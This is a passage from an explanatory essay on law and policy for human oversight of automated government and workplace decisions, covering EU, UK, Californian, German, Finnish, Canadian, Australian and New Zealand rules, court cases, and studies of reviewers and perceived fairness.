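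In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec applied the proposal to past disputes, including the case of the four Uber drivers, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org. They concluded that Uber could have argued that its contracts with drivers required automated fraud detection, even though a person could have made the decisions. The argument is hypothetical, and a court might still have rejected it. The drivers would have kept their right to human intervention, but only after losing their accounts, and they would have earned nothing from Uber while they waited.

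Member governments were less willing than the Commission to change the article's structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the first compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped that change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the second draft dated 17 April, confirmed that the text kept a prohibition with limited exemptions. But the draft also had a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read a law, stating that automation can be necessary for a contract even when it isn't the only way to make the decision. The draft therefore kept much of the practical change, but in a recital, which has less legal force than an article.

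The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, doesn't mention Article 22, so the April draft is the best available guide to the governments' position on it. On 24 November, Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that talks could begin once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. Until the governments and Parliament agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

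### Britain's looser rule

The UK has already gone further by replacing its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with new rules that have applied since February 2026. Organisations must now meet conditions similar to the old exceptions only when a decision uses sensitive data. For other decisions, they can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. A British lender can therefore let software refuse a loan without getting the applicant's consent or showing that automation was necessary for a contract.

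In return, the lender must tell the applicant about the decision, let them respond, have a person intervene if they ask, and let them contest the result. In effect, the law has replaced a restriction on automating the decision with human review on request. A reviewer's real involvement now matters less in determining whether a British firm may automate, and more in determining whether it must provide these safeguards.

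### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and visas. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

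These rules generally do not require a person to decide each case, so an agency could comply by having an official monitor the system and intervene when needed. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

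The AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR also cover different software. The AI Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover the old Dutch child benefit system. Article 22 applies to any solely automated decision with serious effects, whatever kind of software makes it. Article 14 of the AI Act covers a tool that ranks job applicants for a manager, even if the manager really makes the decision, but Article 22 does not apply in that case.

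Article 14 was supposed to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The EU postponed it in the AI part of the same package, which it adopted on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

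### Dismissal by software in California

California has applied the first test to one area, the workplace. Under Senate Bill 947, signed on 30 September 2026, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and is narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025.

The law also requires an employer that "primarily relies" on a system's output for such a decision to have a person corroborate it, according to the National Law Review. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. An employer that uses the output must give the worker a written notice saying that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to ask about it.

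The reviewer can check either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews with witnesses. This choice could change the decision. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker whose scans per hour have fallen. A reviewer who looks only at the scan data will confirm the fall, but one who talks to the worker may learn that the scanner was broken.

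The statute doesn't define "primarily relies", so employers may claim that a score was only one factor among several. But once someone shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the review and notice rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a review cost $30 and the penalty were the only risk, skipping the review would save an employer money on average unless the chance of paying the penalty was above 6%. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which makes skipping it riskier. A collective agreement between a union and an employer can waive the requirements if it meets certain conditions.

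### Automation where nothing is left to choose

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is a choice between outcomes, as when an authority "may" withdraw a permit. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is room to judge whether a condition is met, as when examiners mark a state examination, and courts review that judgement only lightly.

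German courts fully review how authorities apply most vague terms, such as "reliable" in the requirement that a trader be reliable. Section 35a therefore doesn't rule out automating those decisions, even though they can take as much judgement as a discretionary one. Other statutes can replace section 35a. In tax and social security, an authority may fully automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a free-text box on the return, and the return then goes to an official.

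Under Finnish rules in force since May 2023, whether an authority may automate a decision depends more on the individual matter than on the wording of the statute. It may do so if nothing in the decision needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do, such as whether a payment was a loan or wages. People must write the rules that the software follows, which excludes software that learns its own rules. But the authority judges in advance which matters need individual consideration, so an authority with a large backlog has a reason to judge that few do.

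Canada's federal government grades decisions by their likely impact. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, a department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the score places the system at one of four levels. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, where the effects are moderate at most and likely to be reversible. A person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse. One question is whether the system would replace human judgement or discretion, but many other answers also affect the score.

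The Canadian rule is mainly a more finely graded version of the first test. It is stricter than Article 22 for the highest-impact decisions, because a department can't avoid the requirement by obtaining consent. It also depends on departments honestly rating the impact of their own decisions. An official may rate a month without benefits as moderate and reversible, even though a claimant could be evicted in that time.

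### New Zealand's welfare law

New Zealand widened the use of automated decisions in welfare in 2026 with its Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill. The New Zealand Government (2026) said that the ministry would use automation "where decisions are straightforward and do not require discretion", leaving case managers more time for clients. The Green Party (2026) said that the bill enabled automation for "any and all decisions on benefits". In these statements, both dated 29 May, the Greens expected the first reading that day and the minister announced that the bill had passed its third reading, so Parliament apparently had very little time to examine it.

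Both statements can be true, because the minister described how the ministry would use its new power and the Greens described what the power allowed. A promise in a press release doesn't bind a later minister. If the Act itself limits automation to decisions without discretion, a claimant can ask a court to enforce the limit, as in Germany. If it doesn't, the ministry could automate discretionary decisions without going back to Parliament. The minister also mentioned legal requirements on bias, transparency and "appropriate human oversight", but a ministry could satisfy a general duty of oversight without anyone reviewing a particular refusal.

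### Pintarich and the mental process

An Australian case shows how the discretion test can fail in practice and raises the question of whether a computer can make a decision. In 2014 the tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter saying he could settle his debt with a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid. The office later demanded more interest and said the letter had been a mistake. An official had entered details into a computer system that produced letters from a template, but had not decided to waive the rest of the interest.

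In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office, holding that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion, but no official had reached it, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. The third judge, Kerr, disagreed. He warned that automated systems were already changing how agencies make decisions, and that the legal concept of a decision had to change too.

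In this case, the rule that a decision needs a human mind protected the agency rather than the person affected, because it meant the agency was not bound by its own letter. Applied broadly, the rule could also make automated refusals harder to challenge, since many rights of review apply only to a decision. In some areas, including social security, Parliament has avoided this problem by providing that a computer's decision counts as a decision of the official in charge. Such a provision settles whose decision it is, but it doesn't enable the computer to weigh a claimant's circumstances.

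### Job-seekers whose payments stopped

That gap mattered in Australia's system for penalising job-seekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. In 2022 Parliament required officials to consider a person's individual circumstances before cancelling their payment. Nobody updated the software, which went on cancelling payments automatically from April 2022 until July 2024. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found this "contrary to law". It puts the number of people who lost payments at 9,642, but this appears to be 964 followed by a footnote number.

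The agencies' quality checks missed the problem for more than two years, perhaps because they compared each cancellation with the software's rules, which the software was following correctly. Finding the fault required comparing those rules with the statute. The head of the employment department stopped the cancellations after learning of the problem, and the department began to review the cases and pay compensation.

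A legal limit on automating discretionary decisions works only if someone keeps track of which decisions are discretionary. A bill can make a decision discretionary just by changing "must" to "may", but the agency could then need months to rebuild its software and hire people to make that decision.

The discretion test would have caught these cancellations but might have missed Robodebt. The law left no choice about how to calculate a debt, which depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight. The department's mistake was to use average earnings instead. A system can therefore pass a test of discretion alone while applying a clear rule to invented facts.

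A legislature can also satisfy the discretion test by removing the discretion. The Netherlands did something similar before it automated student grants and traffic fines, by writing more detailed rules and fixing the penalties. Alternatively, a legislature can authorise software to make the judgement. In July 2026 the technology news site iTnews reported on a bill that would let computers make "evaluative determinations" for Australia's disability insurance scheme. One evaluative question in the existing scheme is whether a support, such as a wheelchair or a carer's time, is "reasonable and necessary" for a particular person. The discretion test doesn't stop a parliament from authorising software to make such judgements, since parliaments set the test.

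### Does discretion require a person?

The case for keeping discretionary decisions human can be set out in steps.

1. Legislators give officials discretion because they can't foresee every circumstance that should matter.
2. Whoever holds the discretion must therefore be open to circumstances that nobody listed in advance.
3. Software can respond only to circumstances that its designers or its training data covered.
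4. People can respond to others.
5. A decision that involves discretion therefore needs a person.

The first step is often true, but legislators also leave discretion in a statute because they couldn't agree on a rule or wanted ministers to set one later. In those cases an agency may lose little by writing the rule down and automating it.

Courts in Britain, Australia and other common-law countries have long enforced something like the second step. An agency may adopt a policy on how to use its discretion, but it must be willing to depart from the policy when a case warrants it. Lawyers call a refusal to depart from the policy "fettering" the discretion. The software that cancelled job-seekers' payments fettered discretion completely, because no explanation from a job-seeker could change the result.

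But agencies can put much of their discretion into rules without fettering it. Suppose 1,000 people miss an appointment, and hospital records show that 300 of them were being treated that day. Software can excuse those 300 at once, and none of them is worse off for not having an official decide their case. If it then sends the other 700 to officials, everyone who might lose money still gets individual consideration. A person is then needed only where the software would refuse or penalise someone. Those decisions still need a person because no designer can list every good reason for missing an appointment.

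The fourth step is true of people in general, but not of an official who has two minutes per case or who is not allowed to overrule the software, as in Australia's aged care assessments.

People also use discretion unequally, like the Dutch officials who gave women smaller student grants. Suppose that 100 of another 1,000 people who missed appointments had a good reason that no database records. Software that cancels every payment would wrongly cut off those 100. Officials who speak to everyone might recognise 80 of the good reasons, but might also let off 90 of the other 900 people because some officials are more lenient than others. They would then make 110 mistakes, 10 more than the software, by wrongly cutting off 20 people and wrongly letting off 90.

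The officials wrongly cut off 20 people, compared with the software's 100. The software still makes fewer mistakes by this count, but losing an income is usually much worse than keeping one undeservedly. The 90 people the officials wrongly excuse are still a problem, especially if officials are more lenient with people like themselves. An agency can reduce this problem by comparing how often different officials excuse people. Removing the officials would also solve it, but the agency would then treat people with good reasons exactly like people without them.

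Newer software challenges the third step most. A program with fixed rules can't respond to a letter explaining that a claimant missed an appointment to look after a neighbour's child, but a language model can take the letter into account. It may still weigh the reason badly, and the models in the homelessness study did not match experienced caseworkers, but later models could do better. The discretion test in section 35a contains no exception for software that judges well. To defend the test then, its supporters would need a different reason for wanting a person, such as the view that people who may lose their income are owed a decision by someone who can answer for it.

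## Accountability: who answers for the decision

"Answering for" a decision can mean several things, and an institution can provide one of them without the others.

### Reasons, correction, liability and blame

Suppose software stops a father's benefit because it mistakes a loan from his sister for wages. He may want an explanation, his payments restored, compensation for the rent he couldn't pay, or consequences for whoever caused the mistake. These are different kinds of accountability, and an institution can employ someone who provides only one of them.

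| Kind of accountability | What it gives the father | Someone who provides only this |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | An explanation he can check and dispute | A call-centre worker who can read him the file but not change it |
| Being open to correction | A way to reverse the decision | An officer who can restore the payment but can't say why it stopped |
| Bearing legal liability | Compensation, or a penalty for whoever is liable | A professional who is legally responsible for refusals they have no time to read |
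| Taking blame | Someone who faces criticism or discipline | A caseworker whose name is on a letter that software wrote |

Each kind of accountability also requires something different from the institution. A person who gives reasons needs to know the case, and a person who corrects mistakes needs the authority to change the result. A person who takes the blame only needs to be named as the decision-maker. At Cigna, the doctors' signatures let the company argue that a medical director had decided each claim, but a doctor who signed refusals in batches could not have explained a particular one from the patient's records.

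### The argument from answerability

Accountability gives rise to a common argument for keeping people in automated decisions:

1. Someone must answer for any decision that seriously affects a person.
2. Software can't answer for anything.
3. Only a person who took part in a decision can answer for it.
4. So a person must take part in every such decision.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that accuracy alone doesn't make people accept a system's power over them. People also ask whether the system follows rules they recognise, gives reasons they can understand, and lets them challenge the result.

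The second premise is true of liability and blame, since software has no money of its own and no career to lose. It is only partly true of giving reasons and correcting decisions. A program with fixed rules can print the rule and the facts behind a refusal, and it can recalculate an award once someone corrects the facts. A language model can write an explanation, though the reasons it gives may have had little to do with its answer.

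The third premise is most plausible for giving reasons, because someone who has weighed a case is well placed to explain the result. It is least plausible for liability and blame, because employers pay for harm their staff cause and ministers sometimes resign over decisions they never saw. The argument therefore depends on changing the meaning of "answer for". Software can't pay damages, but a person who took no part in the decision can. Taking part also doesn't guarantee that a person can give reasons, since an official who approved 200 proposals yesterday probably can't explain any one of them today.

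A better defence of the third premise is that when an institution answers for a decision, no individual does. Shareholders or taxpayers pay the compensation, and the managers who chose the system may have moved to other jobs. Someone who must personally answer for each decision at least has a motive to be careful. But an official with two minutes per file has little chance to be careful, and the law can instead make the people who control the system personally responsible.

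### New South Wales makes the business answer

In February 2026 the Australian state of New South Wales passed a workplace safety law that does not require a person to take part in automated decisions. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), as passed by the lower house, defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". A business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of such a system doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. When software allocates work, the business must also consider whether this leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance targets, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination.

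Suppose a warehouse's software sets a quota for each worker. The law doesn't require a supervisor to approve the quotas, but if they are so high that people get hurt, the business can't avoid responsibility by saying that no person set them. The law firm Holding Redlich says the business remains responsible even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work.

McCabes' *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from Digital Work Systems* (2026) quotes the minister responsible, Sophie Cotsis, as saying that "managers are responsible for the human impact" when a business delegates tasks to a harmful algorithm. Strictly, the new duties fall on the business, but existing safety law also requires senior officers to exercise due diligence. An officer could breach this duty without ever seeing a worker's quota. According to LegalVision's *WHS And OHS Regulatory Update* (2026), officers who breach it face fines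 of up to about A$447,000 for a middle-category offence, and up to A$2.3 million and possible imprisonment for the most serious category.

The law covers government agencies too. Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin* explains that an inspector could ask whether an agency had assessed a system's effects on stress and fatigue, and whether it had checked that its safeguards worked. A signature on each roster would not show that the agency had done either. The supplier may help with the assessment, but the agency must have evidence that it considered the risks itself.

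SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, says the general duty clarifies one that businesses already had (SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*). Celia Antonovsky, who chairs the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, criticised the bill for failing to recognise that risks such as fatigue are the same whether a person or a machine assigns the task (HR Leader's *The legal implications of the Digital Work Systems Bill* (2026)). Her point may be a good reason to think the law unnecessary, but it also supports holding the same business accountable in both cases.

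The law protects workers, not people applying for benefits or loans. It imposes liability, but doesn't entitle a worker to an explanation or a lower quota. It does let union officials with entry permits require a business to help them inspect a system when they suspect a breach. In June 2026, though, SafeWork NSW listed the main duties as awaiting a start date, so nobody could yet say how well they worked. The law shows that a legislature can hold an institution accountable for its software without requiring a person to take part in each decision, but not that this accountability will satisfy people harmed by the software.

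### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and of the organisations that built or bought it.

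Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies behind the technology blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the investigators, because they had chosen to use a poorly tested system in a city with a large Black population, even though such systems were known to be less accurate on Black faces.

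The detective was only partly a crumple zone. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, and a match from a system with that record was a reason to look for other evidence. They controlled the investigation and could fairly take blame for it, but they did not control the purchase of the system. One way to divide the blame is to ask whether the reviewer had the authority, information, time and competence to prevent the mistake. If they lacked any of these, much of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job.

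Officials have reason to think about blame before anything goes wrong. Albright explained the Kentucky bail results by arguing that a recommendation of leniency protected judges from blame when they released someone. In Detroit, having people involved instead protected the software and those who had bought it. Who is protected may depend on whether the person followed the system's advice and how much freedom the public thinks that person had.

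Neither case measures how much an official's signature shifts blame. The Detroit case shows where companies and a police chief tried to direct the blame, not whether the public agreed. The Kentucky case shows how judges behaved, and fear of blame is only one possible explanation. A direct test would describe the same wrongful refusal to randomly chosen groups of people and change only who made the decision: software alone, software with an official's signature, or an official alone. Participants would rate the official, the managers and the agency separately, because a single question about overall blame would miss any shift from the managers to the official.

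### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green's objection to human oversight is partly about blame. He examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 passed or proposed laws, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, used in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the main principle each relied on.

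| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token reviewer can be enough to avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Wisconsin's approach to risk scores in sentencing | People often override algorithms for the worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | The documents don't define "meaningful", and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

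These numbers don't show how common each approach is around the world. Green found the documents through searches, news stories and academic work. He included the ten on American risk assessments, all of which are in the middle group, because those tools were controversial.

Green first objects that the policies lack evidence that people can do what the policies ask. Twelve of the policies in the first group explicitly let people request human review after a decision. Green replies that this relies on people who have already been harmed to know about the right and use it. The policies in the third group usually call for reviewers who can disagree with the system, understand it, and consider all the relevant information. But reviewers often override systems badly, and explanations can make them trust a wrong answer more. Experiments also suggest that a risk score makes people give risk more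 weight relative to other factors, often without noticing.

Part of this objection has weakened since 2022, because California's rules and the ICO's draft guidance now define in much more detail what human involvement requires. These definitions cover what a reviewer must be able to do, but an institution still needs evidence that its reviewers improve the decisions.

The second flaw is that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. Austria's employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support job-seekers should get. The service praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics raised concerns, it called the result merely a "second opinion" that staff would review. Green thinks this lets an agency credit the algorithm for successes and blame its staff for failures.

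Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. The court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It also required the scores to come with a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

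A defender of the court could reply that a score, as one factor among several, can tip a close case without determining sentences in general. This is coherent, but it requires judges to know how much the score influenced them, and Green cites evidence that people often don't.

Improving the reviewers would not fully resolve Green's objection. Some critics think police shouldn't use facial recognition at all, because it expands surveillance even when it identifies people correctly. A reviewer who removed every false match would not reduce that surveillance, and would make the system easier to defend.

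### Making the agency justify the system

Green wants to move the main safeguard from the individual decision to the agency's choice to use an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify the system in writing. It would have to show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", meaning a purpose for which no algorithm is acceptable, and consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can handle most of the decision-making. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the other two combinations, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that adding the algorithm helps.

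If the agency plans to combine people and software, it also has to test the combination before using it. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by laboratory tests with the staff who would use the system. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring the system, for example by comparing how often staff override the algorithm for people of different races.

The agency would then publish its case and could not use the system until the public or an elected body approved it. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. A U.S. federal agency could instead follow the "notice-and-comment" process, in which it publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

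This proposal would have been a better safeguard in the Robodebt case than a rule requiring an officer's signature. A published justification would have had to explain how the department calculated debts, and outsiders could have pointed out the flaw in averaging. But publication only helps if the agency is honest, and officials willing to leave the averaging out of a Cabinet proposal might have left it out of a public document too.

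Public approval also doesn't show that a system is accurate, and a majority might accept one whose mistakes fall mostly on a minority, so the evidence required in the first stage is especially important. But the burden of proof falls mainly on the algorithm. An office where officials already make biased decisions by hand could keep doing so without passing any similar test. Green notes that an agency can reject an algorithm without keeping the status quo, but his procedure starts only when an agency wants to adopt one. It would be fairer to measure the existing process first and then check whether the new one improves on it.

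### What an imperfect reviewer can still catch

One reply to Green is that a reviewer can be unreliable in general and still stop the worst mistakes. An official who misses a small error in a family's income may still notice a $50,000 debt charged to someone who received $5,000 in benefits. Green himself cites a study of the Allegheny child-welfare tool in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

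In a hypothetical example, software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. Twenty of the errors are gross and cost $50,000 each, while the other 180 cost $500 each. A human reviewer catches 18 of the gross errors and none of the small ones, but also changes 50 correct decisions to wrong ones, at a cost of $500 each.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 232 |
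| Total loss | $1,090,000 | $215,000 |

The agency makes more mistakes with the reviewer, but the reviewer prevents about four-fifths of the loss. An evaluator who counted only mistakes would recommend removing the reviewer.

An automatic check could catch some gross errors more cheaply than a reviewer, for instance by blocking any debt larger than the benefits the person received. A reviewer is more useful for absurd results that nobody thought to write a check for. The reply also depends on each error looking absurd on its own. Many of Robodebt's false debts were for a few thousand dollars, and an officer who saw only the final figure would have had no reason to question it.

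A second reply is that people value being heard, even if it doesn't change the result. Abiri cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when the explanation shows neutrality, respect and attention to what they said. The father who lost his benefit may care that an official listened to his account of the loan. An evaluation based only on accuracy would not count this.

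This reply doesn't require a person to make the first decision. Where explaining every output isn't feasible, Abiri suggests publishing the system's principles in stable form, sending short, plain letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and giving people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. The father could get his hearing at the review, though he might be without money until then. The official who hears him also needs the power to restore the payment. Otherwise, a sympathetic hearing may make him feel respected by a process that can't help him.

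### Whether a human reviewer makes a decision seem fairer

Most early studies of perceived fairness compared software deciding alone with people deciding alone, and participants usually thought people were fairer. One explanation is that people can consider things that are hard to measure. Another is that participants thought a person would be easier to persuade, which is different from being fair.

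These studies can't show what a reviewer adds to software. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, using a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had proposed. They first interviewed 21 people who let out property to holidaymakers, then ran an online experiment with 223 adults in the Global North. Participants read about a report of a suspected illegal rental. In one version, software assessed the property and the result led directly to a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the software's output and decided whether to send the letter.

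Participants thought the process with the civil servant was more capable, more benevolent and more principled. The civil servant's involvement explained about 32% of the variation in ratings of ability, 18% for benevolence and 24% for integrity, though the integrity test was unplanned. Ratings of overall fairness were about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale, a large difference for a single change to the story.

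But even with the civil servant, participants did not find the process kind. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated its benevolence at −0.49 on average with the civil servant and −1.68 without. Benevolence didn't significantly predict fairness once the researchers accounted for perceived ability and integrity. A one-point increase in perceived ability went with a 0.42-point increase in fairness, and the same increase in perceived integrity with a 0.63-point increase. The civil servant seems to have made the process seem fairer mainly by making it look competent and principled, but participants gave all these ratings in one survey, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain.

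Earlier comparisons of software alone with software plus a person were less encouraging. Two studies described by Yurrita and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived fairness. In one, a person supervised every decision, and in the other, a person handled only those where the software was unsure. A third study, by Nagtegaal, found that combining a person with software could make simple decisions seem fairer. For complex decisions, participants preferred the combination to a person deciding alone only when the same participants compared the two directly. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that their result was stronger because their civil servant made the final decision instead of just supervising the software. But they also measured opinions of the decision-maker differently, so this explanation needs a direct test.

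The experiment did not test how people react when they have more at stake. Participants judged someone else's case, and the consequence was a warning letter, not the loss of a home or an income. They also had to trust the description's claim that the civil servant would use their own judgement, and a real property owner would rarely know whether that was true. An agency could therefore improve perceived fairness about as much with a nominal reviewer as with a real one, at least until someone published how few seconds the reviewer spent on each case. This is another form of Green's second objection, because the reviewer's presence reassures people whether or not the review works.

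Some of what people want doesn't depend on a human reviewer. In the interviews, 20 of the 21 property owners judged the system's integrity partly by how its model worked, and many wanted to know exactly which rule they had broken, which an institution could explain in a clear letter. The larger experiment gave only limited support to this preference, because participants did not, overall, rate a system that checked rules as more principled than one that calculated probabilities.

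## Approvals, refusals and appeals

People seldom ask anyone to justify an approval, but an applicant who is refused a visa may demand an explanation, apply again or go to court. Institutions therefore have a motive to let software approve cases and to keep human decision-makers for refusals.

### Why an institution would automate approvals first

Suppose an immigration office receives 10,000 applications, and 8,000 of them clearly meet the requirements. If software approves those, officers only have to review the other 2,000, and every refusal still comes from an officer who can give reasons for it. Automating the refusals too would add a smaller time saving, and the office would have to defend decisions that nobody on its staff had made. The software will also approve some people by mistake, but they won't complain, so the office may never find out.

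A benefit agency concerned only with its budget may prefer to have software refuse claims and people approve them, since it pays for mistaken approvals. An immigration office, by contrast, spends almost nothing when it grants a visitor visa. Software should therefore approve cases alone mostly where a wrong approval costs the institution little, and people should make the refusals where a court or regulator may ask who made them.

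### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has made this preference a public rule. Its tools approve all or part of routine applications but never refuse one or recommend a refusal, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. Applicants for a visitor visa must be eligible, for example by having enough money and a reason to go home, and must pass security and criminal checks. Software sorts the applications by complexity and approves the eligibility of the routine ones. An officer then runs the checks on these, can reverse the eligibility approval, and makes the final decision. An officer fully reviews the complex ones. In a few programmes, including the electronic travel authorisation that many air travellers need instead of a visa, software can approve an application without an officer (IRCC's *Uses of technology across the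 department*).

A 2021 internal playbook, described in The Logic's *Immigration department's internal playbook reveals vision for use of AI*, gives the growing number of applications as a primary reason to automate. Volume doesn't explain why the department automated only approvals, and Canadian law would let it go further. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, cites a section of the immigration statute that allows an automated system to make a decision. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department rated the visa tool's impact as moderate, or level II, at which the federal directive lets software decide alone. A tool that refused people might have scored higher, because the department justified its low estimate of the tool's effect on people's rights partly by noting that it only approves. Still, IRCC seems to keep officers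 for refusals mainly by choice.

Having an officer make each refusal has helped the department in court. In *Haghshenas*, an applicant argued that software called Chinook had helped refuse a work permit. The judge rejected the argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. IRCC says Chinook only displays files in a more convenient form, so the case did not test the tool that sorts visa applications.

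### How a tool that only approves can affect refusals

Software that can only approve applications or pass them to officers can still affect who is refused. In a hypothetical case, two groups each have 1,000 applicants, all of whom qualify. The software approves 800 from the first group and 400 from the second, and officers examine the rest. If the officers wrongly refuse one in ten of the people they examine from each group, the first group receives 20 wrong refusals and the second receives 60.

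Officers might also treat the files differently. IRCC withholds the sorting rules and the system's analysis from them, and trains them not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. But an officer who has to assess eligibility from the beginning can guess that the software didn't find the case routine. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers look for reasons to refuse once a file carries a high-risk flag. She cites internal figures suggesting that they spend under two minutes on each application. She has little direct proof from her own files, having seen risk language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases.

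Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, told the outlet that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted them, and that their records contain no simple note of whether it did. According to the outlet's paraphrase, IRCC replied that its tools "do not make or alter decisions", which is hard to reconcile with the department's own account of automatic approvals.

Das and colleagues compared the official impact assessment, which rated the tool's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. One person described a friend whose transit visa an officer had refused for lack of funds, although he had C$1,500 for a four-hour layover. Others guessed at the bank balance they needed. A pregnant woman wanted her parents' support, but her earlier applications for them had failed, and she worried that another refusal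 could affect their future chances. The rating and the posts could both be accurate, because the rating covers a tool that only approves applications, while the posts describe the whole process.

The study can't show that sorting caused any of these refusals. Only about 5% of the posts were specifically about visitor visas, and people with problems are probably more likely to post. A better test would compare refusal rates for similar applicants whom the software sorted differently. New Canadian Media reports that no independent review has examined whether the tool produces uneven outcomes. The department now attaches officers' decision notes to refusals, but a lawyer quoted by The PIE News doubts that a summary of the final decision will tell applicants much more.

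### Medical denials that need a clinician

American health insurers save money by refusing care, so they have less reason than a visa office to choose to have a person decide refusals. Legislators have made it a requirement. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use software to approve care, but not to deny, delay or change it on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified health professional must make those decisions after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

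Since January 2026, the federal government has tested a similar arrangement in traditional Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. In six states, its WISeR pilot requires advance approval for selected services, including nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds, and uses AI to help review the requests (KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026)). When Medicare's administrators announced the pilot, they said that licensed clinicians would make the final decision to refuse. However, the companies that run the reviews receive a share of the savings, so these clinicians work for firms that gain from refusals. The approval requirements are new, so the pilot also creates refusals that would not have happened before.

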